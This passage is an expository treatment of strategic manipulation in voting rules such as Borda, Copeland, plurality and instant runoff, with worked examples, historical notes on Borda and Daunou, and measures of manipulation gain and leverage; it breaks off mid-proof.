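A voter can sometimes get a better winner by reversing her true ranking, even though this puts her least favourite alternative first. Brandt and colleagues describe seven voters, two with the order ecadb, three with debca and two with abcde. Under Copeland's rule e wins with +2, while a, c and d have 0 and b has −2. If one of the abcde voters submits edcba instead, d beats every other alternative and wins with +4, which gives her her fourth choice instead of her fifth. On the truthful ballots d lost to both a and c by 4 to 3, and her change turns both defeats into 4 to 3 wins. It also moves e above d on her ballot, but d still beats e, by 4 to 3 instead of 5 to 2.

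Under the Borda count, complete reversal never helps. It changes the points of the alternative in place j from m − j to j − 1, a change of 2j − m − 1, which increases with j. The truthful winner therefore gains more points, or loses fewer, than any alternative the voter ranks above it, so none of those can overtake it. The same voter can still manipulate Borda by compromising. The truthful totals are a 12, b 12, c 13, d 16 and e 17, so e wins. If she submits dabce, the totals become a 11, b 11, c 12, d 19 and e 17, and d wins.

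### "Only for honest men"

Burying was the standard complaint against Borda's method from early on. Pierre-Simon Laplace objected in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that voters would rank their favourite's most dangerous rival last, which gave mediocre candidates too great an advantage.

An election from Borda's memoir shows how mediocre candidates could benefit from untruthful ballots. Of 21 voters, one submits abc, seven acb, seven bca and six cba. Borda used this election to attack plurality, which elects a with eight first places although the other thirteen voters rank a last. The Borda count, with 2, 1 and 0 points, gives c 26, b 21 and a 16. Suppose the seven bca voters try to help b by moving c to last place.

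| How many of the seven submit bac | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 21 | 26 | c |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | 22 | c |
| 5 | 21 | 21 | 21 | three-way tie |
| 6 | 22 | 21 | 20 | a |
| 7 | 23 | 21 | 19 | a |

Every point these seven voters take from c goes to a, so b never leads alone. If six or seven of them bury c, they elect a, the alternative they like least and the one Borda designed the method to keep out.

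Barnett, in *The French Connection*, takes Borda's reply about honest men from a 1919 biography by Jean Mascart, published 120 years after Borda's death.

The French Academy's experience with the method was more complicated than Grossi's short account suggests. According to Barnett, the Academy, by then part of the new National Institute, adopted the method for membership elections in 1795 on the advice of the historian and statesman Pierre Daunou. The Institute elected Napoleon Bonaparte by this method, and in March 1800, during a short spell as its president, Bonaparte asked for a review. Daunou carried out the review and opposed the method. One of his objections was that the result between two candidates varies with the number of their competitors and with where voters rank those competitors, which is the same feature that makes burying work. He also complained that some electors at the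 Institute had deliberately put their favourite's strongest rivals at the bottom of the list.

The sources disagree about when and why the method was abandoned. Laplace wrote that experience had led learned societies to abandon it. The biographical page *Jean-Charles de Borda*, relying on Mascart, says that the Academy adopted it around year VI of the revolutionary calendar (1797–98) and apparently dropped it under Bonaparte's influence by year VIII (1799–1800). But Daunou did not present the critical report until July 1801, and Barnett says that the Institute kept using the method for some kinds of election after that. Borda had died in February 1799, so his remark about honest men cannot have been a reply to Daunou's report.

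### Helping a weak opponent into the final

Rules that eliminate alternatives in rounds allow a stranger tactic. Suppose thirteen voters use instant runoff. The manipulator and five others have the preference order abc, three have bca, and four have cab.

| | a | b | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, round 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | b drops out; its ballots pass to c |
| Truthful, round 2 | 6 | – | 7 | c wins |
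| Manipulator submits bac, round 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | b and c tie for last; c drops out; its ballots pass to a |
| Manipulator submits bac, round 2 | 9 | 4 | – | a wins |

If she votes truthfully, c wins, which is her last choice. Her untruthful ballot makes a win, which is her first. By the true preferences, a would lose to c by 6 to 7 but would beat b by 10 to 3, so she gives b her vote to make it a's opponent in the final round. This tactic is often called *pushover*. She raises b because it will lose, whereas a voter who compromises raises an alternative because she would accept it as the winner.

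In this example, whether the lie helps depends on how the rule treats the tie for last place between b and c. If the rule eliminated b instead of c, c would win the final by 7 to 6 and the voter would gain nothing by lying. Some versions of the rule eliminate all the tied alternatives, which would leave only a.

Nurmi gives an example that needs no tie-break but takes two manipulators. Eight voters rank the candidates abc, five cab and four bca. If all vote truthfully, b drops out and c beats a by 9 to 8. If two of the eight submit bac instead, a and b have 6 first places each and c has 5, so c drops out and a beats b by 11 to 6. Nurmi points out that a's supporters have to coordinate, because c still wins if too few of them switch and b wins if too many do.

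The same problem arises in the thirteen-voter election. One or two of the six abc voters can safely switch to bac. If three do, a has 3 first places, b has 6 and c has 4, so a drops out and b wins by 9 to 4. The supporters of b, who like a least, can also spoil the plan. If one of them ranks c first while the manipulator submits bac, b still drops out and c beats a by 7 to 6.

The French presidential election of 2002 shows how much the choice of finalist can matter. France votes in two rounds, and the top two candidates in the first go through to the second. In the first round, Jacques Chirac won less than 20 per cent of the vote, and the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen finished ahead of the Socialist Lionel Jospin. Chirac then beat Le Pen with more than 82 per cent. According to Brandt and colleagues, nobody had to plan this outcome. Supporters of small left-wing parties reportedly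 voted for them in the first round because they assumed that Jospin would get through anyway.

### When a higher ranking makes the winner lose

Reversing the manipulation in the thirteen-voter instant runoff shows that moving a winner up a ballot can make it lose. With the ballot bac, a wins, but if the voter moves a up to first place and changes nothing else, a loses. A rule is *monotonic* if a winner still wins after one or more voters move it up their ballots and keep the other alternatives in the same order. Instant runoff is therefore not monotonic. Brandt and colleagues show this with the same seventeen ballots that Nurmi uses to show manipulation, but make the change in the opposite direction.

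The two are connected in general: any resolute rule that is not monotonic is manipulable. Grossi proves it along the following lines.

Suppose that f elects x at a profile P but not at P′, which differs from P only in that some voters have moved x up. If we change the ballots from P to P′ one at a time, then at some step x stops winning and another alternative, z, wins instead. Let i be the voter whose ballot changes at that step, from B to B⁺. B⁺ ranks x higher than B does but orders the other alternatives in the same way.

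- If B ranks z above x, take B to be voter i's true order. Her truthful ballot elects x. By submitting B⁺ she gets z, which she prefers.
- If B ranks x above z, then so does B⁺, because x has only moved up. Take B⁺ to be her true order. Her truthful ballot elects z. By submitting B she gets x, which she prefers.

One of these cases must hold because x and z are different and the ballots contain no ties. In either case, one voter gains by casting an untruthful ballot while the other voters' ballots stay the same, as the definition of manipulability requires.

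Both cases can arise with the same twelve other voters, namely the five abc, three bca and four cab voters from the instant-runoff election. The manipulator there, whose true order was abc and who submitted bac, is an example of the second case. For the first, give the thirteenth voter the true order bca. If she is truthful, the first places are a 5, b 4 and c 4. The tie eliminates c, and a wins by 9 to 4. This is her worst outcome. If she moves a from the bottom of her ballot to the top and submits abc, the counts are 6, 3 and 4, b drops out, and c beats a by 7 to 6. She has stopped her least favourite alternative from winning by ranking it first. (She could also have got c by submitting cba, an ordinary compromise.)

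Any rule that fails monotonicity lets some voter gain by voting untruthfully in some election, but monotonic rules can be manipulable too. Plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule are all both monotonic and manipulable. They are monotonic because moving an alternative up a ballot never lowers its own score or raises any other alternative's score.

Earlier examples show that all three rules fail a stricter test, which Brandt and colleagues call *down monotonicity*. It requires the winner to stay the same when one voter moves a losing alternative down her ballot and changes nothing else. Almost the same two-case argument shows that any resolute rule that fails this test is also manipulable.

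| Rule | Other ballots | The voter's ballot changes | Losing alternative moved down | Winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | abc, bac | from cba to bca | c | from a to b |
| Borda | bac, bac | from acb to abc | c | from a to b |
| Copeland | bcaed, edcab | from abcde to acbde | b | from a to c |

In the plurality row, if the voter's true order is cba, she gains by making the change shown in the table. In the other two rows, the ballot on the right is her true one, and she gains by making the change in reverse. Brandt and colleagues base their proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on this test. When there are at least three alternatives and each can win, the only resolute rules that pass the test are dictatorships.

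## How much can the manipulator gain?

In the plurality example, voter 3 changed the winner from her third choice to her second, and in the three-alternative instant-runoff election, the manipulator changed it from her last choice to her favourite. We can measure such gains by comparing the truthful outcome with the best outcome the voter could have brought about.

A voter's *option set* contains every alternative that wins under at least one of the m! ballots she could submit while the other ballots stay fixed. If f(B, P(-i)) is the winner when voter i submits the ballot B, her option set is

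Oᵢ = { f(B, P(-i)) : B is any ballot }.

This set depends on the rule and on the others' ballots, but not on her own preferences. Let rᵢ(x) be the position of x in her preference order, so that her favourite has position 1 and her last choice has position m. If her ballot in P is truthful, her largest gain in positions at P is

gᵢ(P) = rᵢ(f(P)) − rᵢ(x*),

where x* is the alternative in Oᵢ that she likes best. The gain is never negative, because the truthful outcome is itself in the option set, and it is never more than m − 1. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when the gain is zero for every voter at every profile. Such a rule always gives a truthful voter her favourite member of her option set.

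In the plurality example, the first two ballots are abc and bac. The third voter's option set is {a, b}, because ranking c first produces a three-way tie, which a wins. Only one of her six possible preference orders lets her gain.

| Third voter's preference order | Truthful outcome | Best in {a, b} | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc, acb or cab | a | a | 0 |
| bac or bca | b | b | 0 |
| cba | a | b | 1 |

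In the four-alternative Borda election, the other twelve voters give 5 points to a, 15 to b, 25 to c and 27 to d. Voter 1 can add at most 3 points to any of these totals, so her option set is {c, d}. With the order abcd, she can gain one position by getting c instead of d. The manipulator in the three-alternative runoff has the order abc and the option set {a, c}, and she gains two positions, the most possible with three alternatives.

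A large lie does not always bring a large gain. The voter who reversed her whole ranking under Copeland's rule had the option set {d, e} and gained one position. Under plurality, if two other voters rank a and b first, a voter whose true order is dbca gains two positions with a single swap, by voting bdca.

### A limit for rules based on scores

Under the Borda count, voter 1 could not have moved the winner from her last choice to her first, whatever ballots the others cast. This follows from a condition that John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick introduced in 1989 to identify voting rules that a computer can quickly work out how to manipulate.

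Conitzer and Walsh's condition requires the rule to give every alternative a score at every profile and elect the one with the highest score, using a fixed order to break ties. The scores must also be monotonic, meaning that if a voter changes her ballot but keeps everything she ranked below x below x, the score of x cannot fall. The rule must also be quick to compute, which does not matter here. Plurality, Borda and the other positional scoring rules meet the condition, and so do Copeland's rule and maximin.

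Let x be a voter's favourite and w her last choice. Let T be her truthful ballot, B any other ballot, and S(T, x) the score of x when she submits T.

- T ranks everything else below x. Switching from B to T therefore cannot lower the score of x, so S(T, x) ≥ S(B, x).
- T ranks nothing below w. Switching from T to B therefore cannot lower the score of w, so S(B, w) ≥ S(T, w).

If w wins when she is truthful, then S(T, w) ≥ S(T, x), and the three inequalities combine:

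S(B, w) ≥ S(T, w) ≥ S(T, x) ≥ S(B, x).

So w still scores at least as high as x after the misreport. If they tie, all four scores are equal, so w and x also tied under the truthful ballot and the tie-breaking order placed w above x. The same order breaks the new tie for w, so x does not win. A voter therefore cannot move the winner from her last choice to her first, and her gain is at most m − 2, which is one position when there are three alternatives.

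Three voters are enough to reach this limit. Suppose the manipulator's order is abcd, the other two voters submit cabd and dcba, and ties go to the alternative earliest in the alphabet. She considers swapping her last two alternatives.

| Rule | Scores of a, b, c, d with abcd | Winner | Scores of a, b, c, d with abdc | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 5, 4, 6, 3 | c | 5, 4, 5, 4 | a |
| Copeland | +1, −1, +3, −3 | c | +1, −1, +1, −1 | a |
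| Maximin | 1, 1, 2, 1 | c | 1, 1, 1, 1 | a |

Her favourite's score stays the same under all three rules. The swap lowers c's score just enough for a to tie with c and win the tie-break, so she gains two positions.

The same construction gives a gain of m − 2 for any larger number m of alternatives. One of the other two voters shares the manipulator's ranking, except that the manipulator's second-to-last choice is at the top, and the other reverses the manipulator's ranking. If the tie-breaking order favours the manipulator's first choice, she again needs only to swap her last two alternatives.

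Under plurality, a voter can never get her favourite elected by ranking another alternative first, but she can change the winner from her last choice to her second choice. The voter with the order dbca did this, so the gain under plurality can reach the limit too.

### Rules that escape the limit

Instant runoff has no score of this kind. A voter gives her favourite as much support as her ballot can provide by ranking it first, but her ballot also affects which opponent her favourite faces in the final. When the manipulator in the three-alternative runoff ranked a first, b was eliminated and a lost to c in the final.

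The gain under instant runoff can be the full m − 1 positions for any m above two. We can extend that election by adding alternatives that nobody ranks first. They drop out before the others and don't affect the rest of the count. If the manipulator ranks all of them between b and c, each adds one position to her gain.

The limit also does not apply to the *amendment procedure*, which Nurmi says the US Congress and the Finnish and Swedish parliaments use. The first two alternatives on an agenda face each other in a majority vote, the winner faces the third, and so on. Suppose the agenda is a, b, c, d, the manipulator's order is dbac, and the other two voters submit acbd and cdba.

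| Her ballot | First vote | Second vote | Third vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbac (truthful) | b beats a | c beats b | c beats d |
| dabc | a beats b | a beats c | d beats a |

The manipulator's single swap changes the winner from her last choice to her first, a gain of three positions. She helps a win the first vote because a then beats c but loses to d, her first choice.

Unlike instant runoff, the amendment procedure is monotonic, because moving a winner up a ballot can only add to its support in its own contests. Monotonicity alone therefore does not limit the gain to m − 2. The proof above also required each alternative to have a score that does not depend on how a voter orders the alternatives below it. Under the amendment procedure, whether d won depended on how the manipulator ranked a and b, although both were below d on her ballot.

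Nurmi believes that gains from last place to first are unusual, and that manipulability may matter less in practice than in theory partly because sincere and manipulated outcomes differ little. The limit for score-based rules does little to support this view, since it still allows a gain of eight positions when there are ten alternatives.

### Small gains and powerful voters

Campbell and Kelly (2009), in *Gains from manipulating social choice rules*, measure a rule by the largest gain in positions that any voter can make at any profile. This value is 0 for a strategy-proof rule. By the arguments above, it is m − 2 for Borda, plurality, Copeland and maximin, and m − 1 for instant runoff.

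By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three alternatives can win, the largest gain is 0 only under a dictatorship. Campbell and Kelly found that a non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners can keep the largest gain small only if "some one individual has a great deal of power" over the result. Berker and colleagues, who quote this finding, regard the measure more as a way to generalise the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem than as a way to tell rules apart.

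*Individual bounded response of social choice functions* (Muto and Sato 2016) describes a rule under which two voters decide the outcome but can gain little by misreporting. The rule takes the top two alternatives on voter 1's ballot and elects whichever of them voter 2 ranks higher. Voter 2 never gains by misreporting, because truthful voting already gives her the better of the two. Voter 1 always gets her first or second choice when she is truthful, so she can never gain more than one position.

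The manipulator can sometimes gain one position. Suppose voter 1's order is abcd and voter 2 ranks b above a and a above c. The truthful outcome is b. If voter 1 submits acbd, voter 2's ballot decides between a and c, and a wins.

This rule has the value 1 for any number of alternatives, and voter 1 is not a dictator. But the voters other than these two have no influence, and any of them may get her own last choice.

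### Rules that respond only slightly to small changes

Muto and Sato studied how far the winner can move when a ballot changes slightly. Their condition, *individual bounded response*, requires that when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on her ballot, the winner either stays the same or changes to an alternative next to the previous winner in her original ranking. The new winner may be one place higher or lower in that ranking, so the condition allows her to gain a place by misreporting.

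Every strategy-proof rule satisfies bounded response. Suppose a voter swaps two adjacent alternatives, y and z, in her ranking and the winner changes. If the old or the new winner were some third alternative, she would rank the two winners in the same order before and after the swap, so either the swap or its reverse would be a profitable misreport. Under a strategy-proof rule, the winner can therefore only change from y to z or from z to y, which is a move of one place in her ranking.

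Bounded response is weaker than strategy-proofness but leads to a similar impossibility. Muto and Sato prove that with at least two voters and three alternatives, the only *efficient* rules that satisfy bounded response are dictatorships. A rule is efficient if it never elects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other alternative to it.

A further result concerns voters who consider only one-swap lies. Suppose a rule must never let such a voter benefit from a swap involving the truthful outcome or an alternative next to it, but may let her gain one position from swaps further away. Every efficient rule that meets even this requirement is a dictatorship.

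Borda, Copeland and maximin fail bounded response in the three-voter example above, where swapping c and d changes the winner from the voter's third choice to her first. The rule in which voter 2 decides between voter 1's top two also fails it, even though it never allows a gain of more than one position. If voter 1's order is abcd and voter 2 ranks c above a and a above b, a wins when voter 1 votes truthfully. If voter 1 instead swaps b and c, the winner is c, which is two places worse for her.

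A rule can satisfy bounded response and still allow very large gains. Muto and Sato give an example for three voters and four alternatives in which the outcome depends only on the voters' first choices.

- If all three voters name the same alternative, it wins.
- If exactly two agree, the third voter's choice wins.
- If all three differ, the alternative that nobody named wins.

The rule is not a dictatorship. This does not contradict the theorem, because the rule is not efficient and can even elect an alternative that all three voters rank last.

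Suppose one of the other two voters names a, the other names b, and the third voter's true order is acdb. If she truthfully names a, two voters agree on a and the rule elects b, her last choice. If she names b instead, the rule elects a, her first choice. She gains three positions, the most possible, although no single swap ever moves the winner by more than one place. She needs three swaps to move b from the bottom of her ballot to the top.

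The impossibility returns if we rule out some of this odd behaviour. Suppose a unanimous first choice must still win, and if all voters have the same three alternatives in their top three places, one of those three must win. Muto and Sato show that the only rules with bounded response are then dictatorships.

### What a position is worth

Counting positions treats every step in a ranking as equally important, but voters with the same ranking can have very different strengths of preference. Berker and colleagues make this point with a larger version of the four-alternative election in which voter 1, whose order is abcd, changes the winner from d to c. The table gives two possible sets of *utilities* for her, numbers that express how much she values each outcome. The last two columns show what she would gain by changing the winner from d to c, as she did in the Borda election, and from c to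 a, as the manipulator did in the three-voter example.

| Utilities of a, b, c, d | From d to c (one position) | From c to a (two positions) |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 99, 98, 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 100, 50, 1, 0 | 1 | 99 |

With the first set of utilities, she mainly wants to keep d out, and one position is worth 49 times as much as the other two together. With the second, she cares most about electing a and hardly minds whether c or d wins. The ballots and the gains in positions are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which set is hers by counting the votes.

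If a voter is unsure how others will vote, her utilities can also determine whether she has reason to misreport. Conitzer and Walsh compare two voters with the order abc, one with utilities 3, 2 and 0 and the other with 3, 1 and 0. Suppose each expects b to win if she votes truthfully, and a or c to win with equal probability if she misreports. Misreporting then has an expected utility of 1.5 for both voters. This is 0.5 less than the first voter's utility for b and 0.5 more than the second's, so only the second would gain on average by misreporting.

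### Expected gains in large electorates

In 2011, Gabriel Carroll, who also proved one of the results about adjacent swaps, proposed measuring a voting rule by the largest expected utility a voter can gain by misreporting. The size of this gain depends on what she may believe about the other voters. A common assumption is that she treats their ballots as independent draws from a single probability distribution, as if each voter had picked a ranking from the same urn. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1. For a voter with utility function u, the measure is the maximum of

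E[u(f(B, P(-i)))] − E[u(f(T, P(-i)))],

where T is her truthful ballot. The maximum covers every preference order, every utility function that fits it, every permitted belief and every misreport B.

Suppose the manipulator in a plurality election has the order cba and expects everyone else to vote for a or b. A truthful vote for c would not change the result. Ties between a and b go to a, so a vote for b changes the result only if the others split evenly. Her expected gain is the probability of an even split multiplied by the difference between her utilities for b and a. If she values c at 1, b almost as much as c, and a at 0, that difference is close to 1.

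| Other voters | Chance of an exact tie if each names a or b with probability 50% | Chance of an exact tie if one is 60% likely and the other 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.00000000003 |

In the even case, the chance is roughly 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of other voters. In the uneven case, it falls exponentially. Because the measure uses the worst permitted belief, plurality's value cannot fall faster than 1/√n unless we exclude beliefs that the contest is close. The largest gain in positions under plurality does not shrink as the electorate grows.

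A voter may misreport even when her expected gain is small. In this example, her truthful ballot has no chance of affecting the result, so she can influence it only by misreporting. If that influence is enough reason for her to vote, it is also enough reason to name b. A small expected gain is more likely to keep her honest if she dislikes lying, or if working out the best lie takes more effort than the expected gain is worth to her.

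*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) reports that Carroll found a limit on how small the expected gain can be made under deterministic rules, which leave nothing to chance. Andrew McLennan had already proved an impossibility theorem for voters who believe that the others' ballots are independent draws from one distribution. Carroll showed that a version of this theorem still holds for deterministic rules if we ignore any expected gain that shrinks faster than 1/n^(3/2), where n is the number of voters. With 10,000 voters, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^(3/2) is 0.000001, although these rates leave out constant factors.

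Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, showed that a randomised rule can approximate any deterministic one while leaving voters little to gain by lying. These results allow an expected gain of order 1/n. They also proved that Gibbard's 1977 impossibility theorem for randomised rules still applies if the gain must shrink faster than 1/n².

*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* avoids these limits by restricting voters to coarse beliefs, which roughly means that they reason with rounded probabilities. Suppose, for example, that voters think in whole percentages and a two-way contest is decided by whether a has more than 50.5 per cent of the vote. No voter can then believe that a's expected share is exactly 50.5 per cent, so the chance that one ballot matters falls exponentially as the electorate grows. The paper constructs efficient rules with exponentially small expected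 gains, including an approximate form of instant runoff.

The paper then removes even these tiny gains. With a very small probability q, a separate procedure that punishes misreporting decides the election. For example, it could draw one ballot and two alternatives at random and elect whichever of the two is higher on that ballot. Any lie reverses at least one pair of alternatives. If their utilities differ by at least α, the liar's expected loss from this procedure is at least

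2qα / (n m(m − 1)).

Truthful voting is best for the manipulator when the punishment for an untruthful ballot is larger than anything she could gain under the ordinary rule. The argument needs a minimum difference α between the utilities of any two alternatives she does not value equally. Without this minimum, she could value two alternatives almost equally. Reversing them would then reduce her utility very little, and a tiny gain could outweigh the punishment.

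## How many honest votes is one untruthful ballot worth?

Berker and colleagues measure the value of an untruthful ballot in honest votes rather than in positions or utilities. They ask how many extra truthful voters with the manipulator's exact preference order would get her a result at least as good as her best misreport. In their example, Alice can spend election day either working out a tactical ballot or driving like-minded neighbours to the polls. A shareholder who can buy more voting shares faces the same choice, as does a party leader who would lose some supporters by recommending a tactical ranking that they refuse to submit.

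The approach comes from auction theory. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer showed that, under standard assumptions, a seller who adds one bidder to a simple auction earns at least as much as one who studies the existing bidders and runs the revenue-maximising auction for them.

### The definition

Let P be a profile of n ballots in which voter i submits her truthful ballot T, and let P + kT be the same profile with k more copies of T. A rule f is *k-augmentation strategy-proof* for n voters if

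f(P + kT) ≽ᵢ f(B, P(-i))

for every such profile P, every voter i and every ballot B, where ≽ᵢ means "at least as good for voter i". The left side has n + k ballots and the right side has n. With k = 0, this is ordinary strategy-proofness.

The *manipulation leverage* of f for n voters is the smallest k such that f meets this condition for k copies and for every larger number. If no such k exists, the leverage is infinite. An earlier version of the paper called it "manipulation potential". If a rule needs a tie-breaking order, its leverage is the highest value over all such orders.

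In the thirteen-voter election with four alternatives, voter 1's true order is abcd. Under both Borda and instant runoff, she can change the winner from d to c by submitting cabd. Adding honest copies of her ballot has very different effects under the two rules. Under Borda, only a few copies are needed to have the same effect as the untruthful ballot.

| Voter 1's side submits | a | b | c | d | Borda winner |
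|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 8 | 17 | 26 | 27 | d |
| cabd | 7 | 16 | 28 | 27 | c |
| abcd and one copy | 11 | 19 | 27 | 27 | c, on the tie-break |
| abcd and two copies | 14 | 21 | 28 | 27 | c |

Under instant runoff, one copy changes nothing, because a still drops out first. With more copies a survives, but then c loses the tie-break with b and drops out, followed by b. Both sets of ballots pass to d, which then has 12 votes against a in the final. Voter 1 and her copies need 12 votes to tie and 13 to win outright, so she needs 11 copies if ties are broken alphabetically and 12, or n − 1, to win under any tie-breaking order.

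### Why every larger number must work too

Under some rules, a voter can bring too many friends. Berker and colleagues show this with 27 voters and five alternatives under instant runoff.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| The manipulator | abcde |
| 3 | acdbe |
| 3 | cedba |
| 5 | dcbea |
| 6 | bcdea |
| 9 | ecdba |

If everyone votes truthfully, d wins. The manipulator can elect c, her third choice, by submitting cabde. With copies of her truthful ballot and alphabetical tie-breaking, the results are as follows.

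| Honest copies added | Winner | Compared with lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | worse |
| 1 to 6 | b | better |
| 7 to 18 | e | worse |
| 19 or more | a | better |

With one to six copies, d drops out before a. Then a drops out too, and its ballots help b beat e. With a seventh copy, b drops out instead of a. The ballots that had counted for b all rank a last, so they pass to e, and e wins, which is the manipulator's worst outcome. She needs 19 copies for a to match e in the final.

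The definition of leverage makes the manipulator safe however many like-minded voters turn up. If leverage were just the smallest number that works, this profile would suggest that one copy is enough, but she would need to know a good deal about the other ballots to stop between one and six. The definition avoids this because it is meant to compare lying with a strategy that needs no such knowledge.

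### Why m − 2 copies are always enough under Borda

Suppose x wins when a voter casts the untruthful ballot B, and let y be any alternative she likes less than x. If she instead votes truthfully and at least m − 2 additional voters cast the same truthful ballot, y does not win.

Let D be y's lead over x on the other voters' ballots, which may be negative.

- Her untruthful ballot can put x at most m − 1 points ahead of y, by ranking x first and y last. Since x wins after the lie, D ≤ m − 1.
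- Her truthful ballot puts x at least one point ahead of y. With k copies, she and they put x at least k + 1 points ahead.
- If k ≥ m − 2, then k + 1 ≥ m − 1 ≥ D, so x scores at least as high as y.

If x and y tie after the copies join, every inequality here must be an equality, so x and y also tied after the lie. Since x won then, the tie-breaking order must put x above y, and it breaks the new tie in favor of x too. The winner is therefore x or something the voter prefers to x. The argument does not depend on n, so the bound is the same for any number of voters.

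The bound is also exact for even n. Take two voters with the ballots abcd and bdca.

| Voter 1's side submits | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | b |
| acdb | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | a |
| abcd and one copy | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | b |
| abcd and two copies | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2 | a |

The untruthful ballot changes the point difference between a and b by two, as much as two honest copies of the ballot can. Adding pairs of voters with the ballots bacd and abdc extends the example to any even number of voters, since each pair gives a and b equal points and keeps them ahead of the other candidates.

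The largest gain under Borda was also m − 2, but it was measured in ranking positions rather than ballots. Plurality has the same maximum gain as Borda but a very different leverage.

### Rules whose leverage grows with the electorate

If 151 of the 303 Roman senators want acquittal (abc), 151 want banishment (bac) and one wants death (cba), a wins the tie under plurality. The senator who wants death can elect b by ranking it first. Copies of that senator's honest ballot add nothing to b's total, so they help only by electing c, which takes 151 copies. In general, plurality's leverage is (n − 1)/2, rounded up. Under Borda with three alternatives, one copy is always enough.

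Under instant runoff with n voters, one untruthful ballot can be worth n − 1 honest votes. This is the maximum for any rule that always elects a majority's first choice, because adding n − 1 copies of the voter's truthful ballot gives her side n of the 2n − 1 ballots, and her favourite wins.

Such rules cannot do much better either. Berker and colleagues prove a lower bound of (n − 1)/2, for odd n, using a weaker majority condition. Under this condition, when voters submit only two different rankings, the first choice of the more common ranking wins. Every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner meets this condition, as does every rule that eliminates alternatives one at a time by points.

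The proof starts with three blocs of (n − 1)/2 voters, whose ballots are abc, bca and cab, with any other alternatives ranked below these three. Whoever wins, at least one bloc gets neither its first nor its second choice. Suppose it is the abc bloc. Removing all but one of its members leaves n voters. If the remaining member submits bca, it becomes the more common of the only two rankings submitted, so b, her second choice, wins. If she instead votes honestly and (n − 1)/2 − 1 honest copies of her are added, the original three blocs are restored and she gets her third choice or worse. That many copies are therefore too few to match her one untruthful ballot.

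*Majoritarian* rules, which depend only on who wins each head-to-head contest and not on the margins, do even worse. Suppose five voters use Copeland's rule, where one submits bca, two submit cab and two submit abc. Then b beats c, c beats a, and a beats b, so all three tie and a wins alphabetically. The bca voter can make c win by submitting cab. Adding one or two honest copies of the bca ballot only widens b's win over c and c's win over a, so a still wins. The cycle breaks only with a third copy, which turns b's defeat by a into a draw.

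Some scoring rules have infinite leverage. Suppose first and second place are worth the same number of points, every voter submits abc, and ties go to b. Then b wins although everyone prefers a. One voter can elect a by moving b to the bottom, but a and b stay tied however many honest abc ballots are added.

| Rule | Leverage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | Exact for even n; an upper limit for every n |
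| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | |
| Instant runoff; plurality with a two-candidate runoff | n − 1 | Lower bound needs m ≥ 4, n ≥ 5 and n − 1 divisible by 4 |
| Black's rule (the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the Borda winner) | n − 1 | Lower bound needs m ≥ 4 and odd n |
| Maximin | About n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | Lower bound needs m ≥ 4 and n − 2 divisible by m − 1 |
| Majoritarian rules | At least n − 2 | Before tie-breaking, the rule treats alternatives alike and elects a lone voter's favourite |
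| Scoring rules with equal points for first and second place | Infinite | |

With six voters and ten alternatives, plurality has a leverage of 3 in this table, lower than Borda's 8. Berker and colleagues prove, for n divisible by 4, that no other positional scoring rule has a lower leverage than both Borda and plurality. Unequal gaps in points between places can raise a rule's leverage. If first, second and third place are worth 4, 1 and 0 points, a lie can put one alternative four points ahead of another, while an honest ballot may put it only one point ahead. Three copies of the honest ballot may then be necessary, compared with one under Borda.

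Borda has low leverage in large electorates, but it can reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first. If three voters submit abc and two submit bca, Borda gives b seven points and a six, so b wins although a majority ranks a first. By the argument with three blocs, any rule that always elected such a majority's first choice would have a leverage that grows with the electorate.

### No anonymous rule has a lower bound for every electorate

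It matters that the limit does not depend on n, because other voters may also add ballots. Suppose every voter chooses between one untruthful ballot and a truthful ballot with k copies. Under Borda with k = m − 2, voting truthfully is then a dominant strategy, however many ballots the others add.

If a rule only follows majorities in the weak sense above, no offer of k extra copies of a truthful ballot is always enough to prevent manipulation. When three voters with the orders abc, bca and cab all accept the offer, at least one of them gets her third choice or worse. If it is the abc voter, she can give up her copies and submit bca instead. There are then k + 2 ballots for bca against k + 1 for cab, so she gets b, her second choice.

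Berker and colleagues then ask how low a limit on leverage can be if it holds for every number of voters n. Suppose a rule is *anonymous* (it treats all voters alike) and each alternative wins at some profile. If its leverage is at most K for every n, then K ≥ m − 2. Borda achieves this minimum, as do slight variants of it.

The reason is easiest to see on a Borda ballot. The ranking abcd puts each alternative one point ahead of the next, so a is three points ahead of d. With m alternatives, the m − 1 gaps between neighbours add up to the gap between top and bottom, so at least one of them is no more than 1/(m − 1) of the whole. A manipulator can use the whole gap against a rival that honest ballots oppose only with the smallest gap.

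Most rules do not add up points, and the hard part of the proof is showing that any rule with bounded leverage behaves somewhat like one that does.

1. Write λ = K + 1. The assumption says that replacing any single ballot with λ copies of a ranking never gives a worse result by that ranking. The proof carries this over to electorates described by the proportions of each ranking.
2. It finds balanced electorates from which arbitrarily small changes can elect any of the m alternatives. Under Borda, an electorate in which every ranking is equally common is one of these. For rules in general, their existence follows from Sperner's lemma, a result about labelling the corners of small triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts.
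3. Near these electorates, each ranking has a weight for each pair x and y, which says how strongly a ballot pushes the result towards x and away from y. Bounded leverage implies that a ranking with x above y pushes at least 1/λ as strongly as any ballot can.
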